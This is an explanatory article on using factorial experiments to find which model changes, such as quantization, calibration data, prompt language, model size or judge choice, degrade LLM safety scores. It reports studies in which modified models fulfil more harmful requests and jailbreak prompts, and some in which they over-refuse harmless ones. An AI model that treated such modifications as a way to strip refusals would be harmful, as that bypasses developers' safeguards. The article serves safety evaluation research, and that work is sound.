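# Factorial experiments for finding which model changes degrade safety

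## Why the cause of a safety loss is hard to identify

A factorial experiment varies several conditions together, in planned combinations, to separate the effect of each from the effects of the others. Agricultural researchers developed the method in the 1920s and 1930s, and most applied sciences now use it. It is useful for studying the safety of large language models because the model people run is often not the one its developer tested. Someone may have compressed it, trained it further or used it in another language. If the altered model fulfils harmful requests that the original refused, anyone repairing it needs to know which change was responsible.

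Studies of compression show how hard it can be to identify the cause of a safety loss. The most common form of compression is quantization, which stores a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits each, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. Three audits of quantized models reached different results. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found that refusal rates fell by about 12 to 68 percentage points (pp) in 7 of 11 builds made with two popular 4-bit methods, while the quality of their text held steady. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, judged ordinary quantization "usually safety-neutral", since 4-bit builds of 7 of their 9 models fulfilled no more harmful requests than the originals did. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's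 Safety Behaviour?*, found that one of two small models became more compliant and the other less.

These findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the audits used different models, quantization methods, prompts and judges. But because all of these differ at once, it is hard to tell which of them explains the different results. Kadadekar and Kaya both tested a 3-billion-parameter build of Llama 3.2, quantized with nominally the same method, GPTQ. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's build fell by 21 pp, while Kaya's build complied with harmful prompts about 5 pp *less* often than its original. But Kadadekar measured refusal on plain harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), a different model labelled the replies, and the two builds were probably not identical files. Kaya suspects the builds, because each has its own pattern of rounding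 errors, so audits of different builds can disagree even about the same model. That may well be right, but comparing these two audits can't establish it.

### Quantization and other modifications

The bit-width is the number of bits used to store each weight. At 4 bits, each weight takes one of sixteen values, and the model shrinks to about a quarter of its original size. Quantizers with the same bit-width can choose these values differently. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest value. GPTQ works through the weights in order, adjusting the remaining ones to compensate for earlier rounding errors. AWQ finds the weights that matter most to the model's internal signals and rescales them so that rounding damages them less. Both GPTQ and AWQ need calibration data, a set of sample texts that the quantizer runs through the model before deciding how to round. GGUF is often listed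 alongside these methods, but it is a file format used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. GGUF files can be made with several rounding schemes, many of which need no calibration data.

The label "4-bit" covers models quantized by different methods. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) made two 4-bit versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The original fulfilled 14.7% of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 11% for the AWQ version and 19% for the version in a plain integer format. The test had 300 requests, so the AWQ version gave 11 fewer harmful replies than the original and the integer version gave 13 more. Chance could account for much of these differences. But a study that tried only one of the methods would have reported either a small improvement or a small loss, and might have attributed it to "4-bit quantization".

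Fine-tuning and pruning are two other common modifications. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to teach it a company's tone or a medical vocabulary. Pruning deletes weights, or whole parts of the network, that seem to contribute little. Each combines several changes. Fine-tuning, for example, exposes a model to new data, but it also puts the model through a technical process that may include quantization. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) separates the two by comparing ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning on text the model had generated itself, which kept the process but removed most of the novelty. Safety fell much less with the self-generated text, which suggests that new data was the main cause of the loss.

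### How a model gets a safety score

A typical safety test sends a model several hundred harmful requests and sorts the replies. A refusal is a reply that declines to help. The share of requests that the model fulfils is its harmful-compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. Few teams can afford to have people read every reply, so a second language model, called the judge, usually sorts them using a prompt that defines what counts as harmful. In *Beyond Creed* (2026), for example, the judge labels each reply as refuse, comply or borderline, and its prompt states that a disclaimer does not excuse a reply that still gives usable help.

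Judges are fairly accurate, but they make errors. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) found that their judge agreed with human raters on 92% of replies. Kaya's judge agreed with human raters on 78% to 90%, depending on the model under test. Two judges can also disagree more about one model's replies than another's. In *Beyond Creed*, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two judge models reached 0.81 on replies from Llama but only 0.58 on replies from Qwen. Judgments also vary with the wording of the judge's prompt. To study this, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 judge prompts based on a single definition of harm in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*

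Replies from a damaged model are harder to judge. When Agnihotri and colleagues quantized a smaller Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to 4 bits, its harmful-compliance rate rose from 57% to 78%. But a separate check for repeated phrases marked 42% of the 4-bit replies as incoherent. These percentages add up to about 120%, so at least about 20% of the replies were marked incoherent even though the judge had labeled them "fulfilled". Some of the apparent loss of safety may therefore be a loss of coherence.

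An experiment can also miss a safety loss if it measures too few behaviors. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that some models' refusals stayed intact at lower precision while the bias in their open-ended answers grew worse, so an audit that counted only refusals would have missed the added bias.

### Factors, effects and confounding

In experimental design, a *factor* is something the experimenter varies, such as bit-width, and a *level* is one of its settings, such as 4 bits. A *cell* is a combination of one level from each factor.

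Suppose a person takes a reaction test on four evenings: once after a hay-fever tablet, once after a glass of wine, once after both and once after neither. The two factors, tablet and wine, each have two levels (taken or not), which makes four cells. Each cell records the number of mistakes made that evening.

| | No wine | One glass of wine |
|---|---|---|
| No tablet | 2 | 5 |
| Tablet | 4 | 15 |

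The tablet adds 2 mistakes on an evening without wine and 10 on an evening with wine. Its *main effect* is the average of the two, 6 mistakes, which is wrong for both evenings because the tablet's effect depends on the wine. This dependence is an *interaction*. If the tablet added the same number of mistakes with and without wine, there would be no interaction, and the main effect would be correct for both evenings.

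Now suppose that the person always has the tablet and wine together, or has neither. We can then compare only the evenings with neither, which have 2 mistakes, and the evenings with both, which have 15. The rise of 13 is real, but we cannot tell how much of it comes from the tablet and how much from the wine, and more dinners of the same kind would not help. The two factors are *confounded*, meaning that they vary together, so we cannot separate their effects from the data.

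Interactions and confounding both occur in tests of language models. Kharinaev and colleagues quantized a Llama model and a Mistral model to 4 bits with three methods. On their harder set of questions, the QUIK method left Llama's safety unchanged, the best result of the three, but lowered Mistral's by more than 8 percentage points, the worst result. This is an interaction, because the safest method depends on the model. The paper by Agnihotri and colleagues contains an example of confounding. It reports a harmful-compliance rate for the unmodified Qwen3-4B of 14.7% in one part and 35.9% in another. The two parts use different judges, but they also differ in prompt selection and test set-up, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap.

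### Changing one factor at a time

Experimenters usually try to avoid confounding by changing one factor at a time and holding the rest fixed. They pick a baseline, such as the 16-bit model with English prompts and a particular judge, and quantize the model while keeping the prompts and judge the same. Then they return to the baseline and change only the language, and repeat this for each remaining factor. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this the most common starting point in practice and recommends it when there are many settings to explore and little time. The method requires few runs, and its results are easy to plot.

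*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) observes that quantization studies typically compare the full-precision model with only one quantized version, in one family of models. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) points out that published improvements to language models are usually measured against different baselines, so builders must guess whether the improvements will still help when combined.

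One-at-a-time testing has two weaknesses. First, it cannot detect interactions. In the reaction test, it would cover three of the four evenings, leaving out the one with both the tablet and the wine. From a baseline of 2 mistakes, it would find 2 more for the tablet and 3 more for the wine. Adding these gives an expected 7 mistakes after both, but the true figure is 15. One-at-a-time testing also misses changes that have an effect only in combination. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) explains that if two components help only when combined, testing each alone reveals nothing.

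A change can also look more useful than it is when tested alone. In *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, one feature raised answer quality by 0.29 points on a five-point scale on its own, but by only about 0.06 when another feature was also on. Testing one feature at a time would have shown only the 0.29-point gain and given no reason to look further. This interaction may be due to chance, though. It was the only clear one among the eleven tested, about as many as chance would produce, and it shrank when other judges did the scoring.

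People often use a combination of model changes that has not been tested for safety. A team that has measured a 4-bit model in English and a 16-bit model in Korean can estimate the safety of the 4-bit model in Korean only by assuming that the two effects add up. The project behind Kadadekar's audit made a similar assumption about quantization and concurrency (serving many requests at once). Its write-up, Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137*, acknowledges that no factorial test had checked the assumption.

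The second weakness is that each run away from the baseline helps answer only one question, which wastes data. The replies collected to study language all come from the 16-bit model, so they add nothing to what the team knows about bit-width. A design that also ran the 4-bit model in Korean could use the same replies for both questions.

### From field trials to factorial design

Factorial experiments come from agricultural research. The statistician Ronald Fisher joined Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, in 1919. Yields in its field trials depended on the crop variety, the manure and the patch of soil. According to Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, Fisher and a colleague published in 1923 the first table to separate the main effects of variety and manure from their interaction. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher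 (1926) set out the principles of designing such trials and rejected the idea that a scientist should investigate only one question at a time. In *The Contributions of Rothamsted to the Development of the Science of Statistics*, Fisher (1934) described trials in which all 144 plots helped to answer every question, whereas three separate experiments would have had only 48 plots each. Frank Yates, also at Rothamsted, wrote a working manual for the approach, *The design and analysis of factorial experiments*. Yates (1937) defined a factorial experiment as one that includes all combinations of several sets of treatments, and noted that it shows both how the outcome responds to each factor and how that response changes with the levels of the others.

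### Five factors to separate

In the example used throughout the following sections, a language model replaces the field, and five factors replace variety and manure: bit-width, calibration data, language, model size and the judge. Calibration data is included because a quantizer that has seen only harmless text may round the weights differently from one that has seen harmful requests; *Q-resafe* (2025) covers both kinds of data. For language, Kadadekar's audit used only English prompts, but *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tests quantized models in English, Korean and Arabic. Model size mattered in the work of Agnihotri and colleagues, where the same plain 4-bit format raised harmful compliance by about 4 percentage points in the 4-billion-parameter model and by 21 in the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

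Even with only two levels each, these five factors make 32 combinations. Bit-width, calibration data and model size are set when the model is built, while language varies with users' requests. The judge only scores the replies, but changing it can shift the safety score as much as changing the model's weights.

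## Defining each factor and its control

A difference between two runs can be attributed to a factor only if nothing else changed with it. The experimenter therefore needs a *control*, a run that matches another in everything except that factor. If the person in the reaction test drinks wine only with a late dinner, the control is an evening with the same late dinner and no wine. Choosing a control for a language model takes some care, because a label such as "4-bit" or "Korean" stands for many settings.

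### What changes along with each factor

| Factor | What often changes with it | A cleaner comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-width | Quantization method, group size, the program that runs the model | 8 and 4 bits with the same method, group size and program |
| Calibration data | Source, language, number of samples | Equal amounts of text that differ only in content |
| Model size | Model family, training data | Two sizes from one release of one family |
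| Language | Translation quality, how much of the prompt is in the new language | The same requests and the same translation system |
| Judge | The judge model, its prompt, its definition of harm | Two judge models with one prompt |

Choosing a bit-width also involves choosing a group size. A quantizer splits the weights into groups, each with its own scale. Smaller groups follow the original weights more closely but need more scales, so a 4-bit build takes 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 and 5 bits with groups of 32. Kaya made several 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B and compared each with the original on the same harmful requests. Harmful compliance rose by 4.1 pp with groups of 32, by 6.2 pp with groups of 64 and by 8.0 pp with a recipe that keeps some weights at 6 bits. With MXFP4, a different 4-bit format, it fell by 0.7 pp, which is well within chance. Kadadekar's audit also found that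 the size of the change at 4 bits depended on the method.

Changing a model's format may also change the program that runs it, since some formats work in only one program. Kaya ran most builds in mlx-lm, a program for Apple computers, and the GGUF builds in llama.cpp. To separate the effect of the format from that of the program, Kaya also ran a full-precision copy of each model in llama.cpp and compared the GGUF builds with it. The full-precision copies in the two programs differed by 2.5 pp for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.8 pp for Llama-3.2-3B. Neither gap was statistically significant, but the Qwen gap is about twice the 1.2 pp shift Kaya measured for Qwen's 4-bit GGUF build, so comparing that build with the mlx-lm copy could have changed the sign of the result.

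Calibration data affects a build through the quantizer's calculations. GPTQ runs the sample texts through the model, stores the resulting internal signals in a matrix X, and computes H = 2XXᵀ + λI, where λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. It uses the inverse of H to set the size of its adjustments, so they depend on which signals tended to occur together in the sample texts. AWQ uses only the average size of each signal.

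Two sets of calibration texts can differ in language, source and length at once. In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) tried to vary only the language. They held the model, the quantizer, the bit-width, the group size and the total amount of text fixed. They machine-translated the English calibration set to keep the content the same, and also used native text to check whether the results came from the translation. Most of the non-English and multilingual sets lowered the quantized models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by up to 3.5 points. But the multilingual sets also had a wider vocabulary and longer samples, so the mix of languages was not the only difference. Perplexity doesn't measure refusal, so these results leave open whether calibration language affects safety.

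Chimoto and colleagues also concluded that GPTQ is more sensitive to calibration language than AWQ, but that comparison is less well controlled. The English baseline for GPTQ had 1,024 samples of 1,042 tokens (words or pieces of words) from one text collection, and the baseline for AWQ had 512 samples of 512 tokens from another. GPTQ therefore had about four times as much English text.

The amount of calibration text affects results by itself. In *Two For The Price Of One* (2026), a pruning study, raising the number of calibration samples from 32 to 256 lowered the perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 21.1 to 19.1, with all other settings fixed. Harmful text is scarcer than harmless text, so a team could easily compare a small harmful set with a large harmless one, and would then be unable to separate the effect of content from the effect of quantity. *Towards Robust Calibration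 Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) avoids this by varying amount, language and subject matter in separate experiments with a fixed pruning setup, but this design cannot show whether the three interact.

*Q-resafe* did measure safety, but the three quantization methods that received example texts also fine-tuned the model on them. With one of these methods, AQLM, a 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B fulfilled 18.5% of harmful requests after quantization with ten harmless examples and 77.4% after quantization with ten harmful ones. This large rise may come from training on harmful answers, so it may be weak evidence about quantizers that use the same text only to guide rounding.

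For model size, the main danger is comparing models from different families. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that fulfilled 52.1% of harmful requests and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that fulfilled 5.8%. Attributing that 46-point gap to one billion extra parameters would be an obvious mistake, but the same mistake is harder to spot when the sizes are 3 and 70 billion. Using two sizes from one family removes much of the problem but may not remove all of it, because a developer can train the smaller model on different data or give it different safety training. A careful report would name the two models and treat "size" as shorthand for all the differences between them.

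### Which part of a prompt changes language

Most multilingual safety tests translate the whole prompt, but *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) translated two parts of each harmful prompt separately. The request says what the assistant should produce, and the operation says what it should be about. In a harmless prompt such as "Write a poem about autumn leaves", the request would be "Write a poem" and the operation would be "autumn leaves". Each part could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine versions of every prompt. The connecting words stayed in English throughout. If these words had followed the language of the request, every change to the request's language would have changed them as well.

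In the main comparison, the researchers translate only the request in one version and only the operation in the other, into the same language. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 5.3 percentage points more often when the request was translated than when the operation was, in both Spanish and Chinese. DeepSeek showed the same gap in Spanish but a gap of −0.5 points in Chinese. None of these four results was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In a later, exploratory run, Mistral Small 4 had a gap of 13.7 points in Spanish, which was significant after correction. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of prompts in every version, which left little room for a difference.

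Even this design does not fully isolate the factor, because the operation part is usually longer than the request, averaging 14.3 characters in Chinese against 5.3. Swapping which part is in Chinese therefore also changes how much of the prompt is in Chinese. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their result as comparing whole parts, not grammatical positions.

They had found a similar problem in their pilot. Some prompts contained an extra qualifying phrase, written in the same language as the operation part. One version of these prompts had two translated phrases and the other had one, and their rates of unsafe replies differed by 13.2 percentage points. In prompts without the extra phrase, the difference was zero. The extra phrase may not be the whole explanation, because the two groups contained different prompts and the contrast between them depended partly on how the researchers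 combined repeated replies. From then on, they kept qualifying phrases in English.

Because translation quality was another concern, the researchers used one translation service throughout and translated each phrase back into English to see how closely it matched the original. Request phrases matched slightly better than operation phrases. The researchers then split the prompts by which part had matched better. The three positive gaps stayed positive in both halves, although the estimates were imprecise because each half contained fewer prompts.

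The limit on reply length was nearly another confounder. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10% of one model's replies, and the share differed by up to 6.8 percentage points among the nine versions. A judge would have read more incomplete replies from some versions than from others. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced the share cut off to 0.8% for Gemini and zero for DeepSeek.

These controls reduced the sample from 300 prompts to 190, because a prompt entered the analysis only if all nine of its versions passed automatic checks. The checks removed all 45 prompts about copyright and 17 of the 20 about chemical and biological harm. The comparison is fairer for the prompts that remain, but it covers fewer kinds of harm than the original set.

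### What counts as a change of judge

Changing the judge can also change the definition of harm. Kaya's main judge, a Qwen model, checked whether a reply did what the user had asked. The second, Llama Guard 3, was trained to flag unsafe text. For the same pairs of replies from Qwen2.5-3B, the measured rise at 4 bits was 6.2 pp with the first judge and 11.0 pp with the second. Because the judges used different criteria, the gap does not show that one is stricter than the other.

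A study comparing judge models should give each judge the same prompt, because rewording the prompt can also shift scores. Zhou and colleagues gave the same prompt to judges from two companies. Changing the judge altered the eight gaps they measured on Gemini and DeepSeek, four for refusal and four for unsafe replies, by at most 1.1 percentage points. In their pilot, however, it had raised the overall share of replies labeled unsafe from 6.4% to 17.4%. If a judge is equally strict toward both versions of a prompt, its strictness largely cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, but it still affects each rate. A team loses this cancellation if it scores its baseline with one judge and its modified model with another.

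### Combinations that cannot exist

A full-precision model is not quantized, so it has no calibration data. Crossing three bit-widths (16, 8 and 4) with two sets of calibration text therefore gives five distinct builds rather than six: the original and four quantized ones.

Hung, Joseph and Melkote (2015), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments with Branching and Nested Factors*, define a *nested factor* as one that exists only within certain levels of another factor, which they call the *branching factor*. In their example, the branching factor is the edge shape of a cutting tool. A chamfered edge has an angle and a length to set, which are nested factors, but a honed edge has neither. Cutting speed applies to both shapes, so it is a *shared factor*. In the running example, the branching factor is whether the model is quantized, calibration data is nested within "quantized", and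 language, model size and judge are shared.

Statistics courses often use "nested" for a slightly different case. Penn State describes an experiment with three manufacturers, each with two sites. Site 1 of one manufacturer is a different place from site 1 of another, so the label "site 1" is meaningless without the manufacturer's name. Penn State's *Nested Treatment Design* denotes such an effect by β with the subscript j(i), meaning level j within level i. In quantized models, by contrast, the same calibration text can guide rounding at both 8 bits and 4 bits, so experimenters can cross calibration text with bit width and estimate their interaction.

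Suppose that the original model fulfils 10% of harmful requests and the quantized builds give these invented results:

| Calibration text | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 11% | 16% |
| Includes harmful requests | 12% | 24% |

Harmful calibration text adds 1 pp at 8 bits and 8 pp at 4 bits, so its main effect is 4.5 pp. If an analyst completed the table by copying the original model's 10% into both 16-bit cells, calibration text would appear to have no effect at 16 bits, and its main effect would fall to 3 pp, the average of 0, 1 and 8. The table would also show an interaction between calibration text and the step from 16 to 8 bits, although no one had measured the effect of calibration text at 16 bits.

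*Q-resafe* contains a table with copied figures of this kind. The table lists AWQ as a method without calibration data and prints the same rate, 42.4% for the 4-bit Llama build, under all three kinds of data. But AWQ does use calibration text (Kaya's AWQ builds used 128 samples), so *Q-resafe* could have measured the rate separately for each kind. The AWQ row is also not comparable with the other rows, because *Q-resafe* used a different attack to measure it.

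The remedy is to cross calibration data only with the quantized levels and keep the full-precision model outside the grid as a control. With two quantized bit-widths, two calibration sets and two model sizes, the experiment needs eight quantized builds, plus one original of each size. Testing every build in two languages with two judges gives 32 cells for the factorial part and 8 for the controls. The 32 cells are used to estimate the effects of calibration data and of going from 8 to 4 bits. Comparing each quantized build with the original of the same size shows how much safety it lost. Quantization methods that use no calibration text, such as rounding to the nearest value, also belong outside the grid.

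A cell can also be empty by accident. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B predicted text so badly that Kaya left it out of the analysis. Another implementation of GPTQ might have filled that cell, whereas the cell for a full-precision model with calibration data must stay empty.

### A control matched to the training procedure

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado studied how to keep a model safe while fine-tuning it on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Ordinary fine-tuning made both of their main models less safe, whatever the order of the tasks. A common remedy is *replay*, which mixes stored examples of good behavior into the new training data. The researchers added 500 such examples to each task's 5,000 training examples. Of these 500, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a harmless request with a helpful answer.

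A model can learn from these examples in two ways. In supervised replay, it learns to produce the stored answers. In distillation, it learns to match the numerical scores that the original model gave to each possible next token. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado turned each method on or off through the coefficients of the training loss:

L = L(task) + β · L(stored answers) + α · L(original scores)

Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gives a 2×2 factorial experiment. The researchers call the four conditions Plain (neither method), ER (supervised replay), DER (distillation) and DER++ (both).

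The first version of Plain was not a clean control. It ran for 936 training updates per task, while the other three conditions ran for 1,032 because the stored examples made their data sets larger. Plain also grouped examples of similar length into batches, and the others did not. So any difference between Plain and ER could reflect the stored answers, the extra updates or the batching.

To check this, the researchers added a condition called Matched Plain. It used the same training program as the replay conditions, with the stored examples in the batches, but set α and β to zero and left those examples out of the loss. Matched Plain and the replay conditions therefore had the same number of updates and the same batching, and differed only in the terms of the loss. The table gives harmful-compliance rates, averaged over three task orders.

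| Condition | Supervised replay | Distillation | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | No | 69.6% | 38.3% |
| Matched Plain | No | No | 71.2% | 41.7% |
| ER | Yes | No | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| DER | No | Yes | 46.7% | 4.9% |
| DER++ | Yes | Yes | 7.1% | 1.4% |

The interaction is (DER++ − DER) − (ER − Plain), which is the effect of supervised replay with distillation minus its effect without distillation. For Mistral, this is (7.1 − 46.7) − (1.0 − 69.6), or +29.0 pp, because supervised replay lowered harmful compliance by 68.6 pp without distillation but by only 39.6 pp with it. For Llama, the interaction is +33.6 pp. Using Matched Plain as the control instead of Plain gives +30.6 pp for Mistral and +37.0 pp for Llama, so the choice of control slightly changes the size of the interaction but not the conclusion.

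Much of this interaction arises because a rate cannot fall below zero. If the effects simply added up, DER++ would have a rate of 1.0 + 46.7 − 69.6, or −21.9%, for Mistral and −32.2% for Llama. Given the other three rates, the interaction therefore had to be at least 22 pp for Mistral and 32 pp for Llama. The benefits of the two methods do overlap, but this is weak evidence that one method interferes with the other inside the model. The zero limit does not constrain over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, in this case. On one set of harmless prompts, its interaction was about −16 pp for both models, so distillation reduced the extra refusals caused by supervised replay. Changing the control moved these figures by at most 0.4 pp.

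Matched Plain covered three of the six task orders, with one random seed. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note that its small differences from Plain do not prove the two equivalent. For Llama, the choice of task orders mattered at least as much. Plain averaged 38.3% over these three orders but 33.5% over all six. Two of the three end with science questions, which left the models least safe when they came last. The four conditions share the same orders, so this choice does not favor any of them, but it does affect the size of the interaction. Automatic judges produced all the rates, and no human checked them.

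### Matched rounding errors and an 8-bit null

Quantization changes nearly every weight by a small amount. If a 4-bit build behaves differently from its original, the cause could be the particular pattern of these changes or just their overall size. Comparing the build only with the original cannot distinguish these explanations, so Kaya made artificial builds as further controls.

For each weight matrix W, Kaya calculated the rounding error E, the quantized weights minus the original ones. Adding E to W reproduces the 4-bit build at full precision, which checks the calculation. Subtracting E gives a build with an error of the same size and the opposite sign. Shuffling E within each group keeps the individual errors but destroys their arrangement, while replacing E with Gaussian noise of the same size also removes the individual values. Halving or doubling E changes its size but keeps its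 pattern.

Kaya ran this comparison on the two models whose behavior had changed at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-3B received 562 harmful requests with the opening of its reply fixed in advance, and Llama-3.2-3B received 400 jailbreak prompts. The figures are percentage-point changes in harmful compliance from the original model.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
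| Same error, added at full precision | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Opposite sign | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian error (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| 8-bit build | +0.7 | −1.3 |

The six random builds average +0.4 pp for Qwen and −1.1 pp for Llama, far from the real shifts. Reversing the sign of the error reversed the estimated shift in both models, and larger errors gave larger shifts. Kaya concluded that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error. The evidence is stronger for Qwen, because Llama's three shuffled builds average −4.8 pp, nearly half the real shift. Some of Llama's change may therefore come from the sizes of the errors within each group rather than their arrangement. Neither opposite-sign result is statistically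 significant by itself, and six random builds give only a rough idea of how large a shift a random error of this size can cause.

The 8-bit build served as a *null*, a change that should have little or no effect, to show how much the results vary anyway. Running the original twice gave identical text every time. At 8 bits, in the test with fixed openings, only 8% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies and 35% of Llama's matched the original word for word, and the judge's label changed on about 10% of prompts for each model. The label changes nearly canceled, so the rate of harmful replies shifted by only +0.7 and −1.2 pp. At 4 bits, about 18% of the labels changed for each model, but Llama's changes canceled completely. Counting changed labels would have suggested that quantization had a large effect on Llama in this test, even though its rate of harmful replies stayed the same. Kaya therefore based the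 conclusions on paired tests of the change in the rate.

An 8-bit build is still a quantized model, so using it as a null assumes that 8-bit quantization has a negligible effect. The data mostly support this assumption. One 8-bit build of Llama, in llama.cpp, complied 2.8 percentage points less often than the original model, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

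The size of Qwen's shift depends heavily on who labels the replies. Kaya labelled 800 replies without knowing which build had produced them. By these labels, the shift was +19.4 pp (95% interval 6 to 33), three times the judge's estimate. Kaya and the judge agreed least often on Qwen, and most of their disagreements were over replies cut off at the 128-token limit just as they began to comply, which Kaya tended to count as harmful and the judge did not. Kaya was the only human labeller and covered only the test with fixed openings, so Llama's 10.3 pp drop was measured only with automatic judges, although Llama Guard's labels also show a drop, of 7.2 pp.

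Kaya tested only three models, all with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The third, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either test. Kaya does not extend the results to 4-bit quantization in general and recommends comparing each 4-bit build with its own original.

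## How confounded comparisons name the wrong cause

Zhang's study of judge prompts contains two experiments on the same replies. In the main experiment, a single judge model used all 12 prompts. A supplementary experiment divided the prompts among three judge models. We can therefore use the main experiment to check what the supplementary one seems to show about the judges.

### Twelve prompts and one judge

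Zhang's prompts differ in two planned ways. With half of them, the judge splits a reply into separate claims and assesses each one (atomic), and with the other half it gives a single overall verdict (holistic). Half of each group also include an identity for the judge, such as "a senior AI safety evaluator", while the rest only state the task (neutral). Each of the four combinations has three versions, v1, v2 and v3, which differ only in phrasing. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4-6, used every prompt to assess six models' replies to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test.

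Depending on the prompt, DeepSeek V3's harmful-compliance rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points (95% interval 20 to 29), while GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points. The prompt also changed how some models ranked. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Sonnet with one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower rate with another (15.0% against 16.8%). The rate for copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test, varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Without those requests, the overall results would probably have varied much less between prompts.

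The phrasing of the prompts mattered more than the planned differences between them. Holistic prompts averaged 13.6% and atomic ones 10.7%, while neutral prompts averaged 12.9% and identity prompts 11.4%. Averaging Zhang's published rates by phrasing gives 17.0% for the v3 prompts and 9.7% for v1 and v2 together. The v3 identity prompts call the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", and Zhang suggests that such wording may make it stricter. But the v3 prompts without an identity gave rates at least as high, so that phrase can't be the main reason the v3 rates are higher.

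### Different prompts for different judges

In the supplementary experiment, Sonnet used the v1 and v2 atomic prompts, MiniMax M2 used the v1 and v2 holistic prompts, and GLM-5 used all the v3 prompts. Zhang calls this design partially confounded and says it does not cleanly separate the judge model from the prompt wording. On average, GLM-5 labeled 14.2% of replies harmful, MiniMax 8.6% and Sonnet 7.9%. A reader who saw only these averages would conclude that GLM-5 is by far the harshest judge.

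But Sonnet also used the v3 prompts in the main experiment. The fourth column below is the unweighted average of Sonnet's rates over the six models under test, calculated from Zhang's published table. Zhang does not report this average.

| Prompts | Judge in the supplementary experiment | That judge's rate | Sonnet's rate on the same prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 and v2, atomic | Sonnet | 7.9% | 7.8% | +0.1 pp |
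| v1 and v2, holistic | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% | −3.0 pp |
| v3, atomic and holistic | GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% | −2.8 pp |

On equal prompts, GLM-5 is about 2.8 pp more lenient than Sonnet. It appeared 6.3 pp harsher because the two models had different prompts, and moving Sonnet from its own prompts to the v3 set raises its rate by about 9.1 pp. MiniMax's result also changes sign, from 0.7 pp harsher than Sonnet to 3.0 pp more lenient. The averaging is probably close to Zhang's own, since Sonnet's calculated average of 7.8% in the top row almost matches the published 7.9%.

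GLM-5 and MiniMax had no prompts in common, so the only way to compare them is through Sonnet. The published gap between them is 5.6 pp. "Lenient" here means only that a judge labeled fewer replies harmful than Sonnet did, since Zhang had no human labels to show which judge was right. Relative to Sonnet, GLM-5 and MiniMax are almost equally lenient, but this holds for any one prompt only if a judge's leniency is the same on all prompts, which neither experiment tested. The published averages also aren't enough to calculate a confidence interval for the 2.8 pp difference. All three judges were among the six models under test, so each scored some of its own replies.

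The same confounding affects Zhang's comparison of wording with judge choice. Zhang measured the difference between each tested model's highest and lowest rates. This difference averaged 13.4 percentage points with Sonnet as the only judge and 11.4 with three judges, and Zhang concluded that wording produces about as much variation as changing the judge. But a lenient judge had used the strictest prompts, so the effects of wording and judge partly canceled. Giving each judge some prompts of every kind would have avoided this, and a later section describes how to balance such assignments.

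### A judge that is less accurate in one language

Giving one judge every reply, with the same prompt, removes that kind of confounding. A false result can still arise if the judge makes more mistakes in some cells than in others. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful replies that it labels harmful, and its *specificity* is the share of truly safe replies that it labels safe. If the true harmful-compliance rate is p, the judge will report on average

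observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses the same formula for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The left-hand term counts the harmful replies the judge catches, and the right-hand term counts its false alarms.

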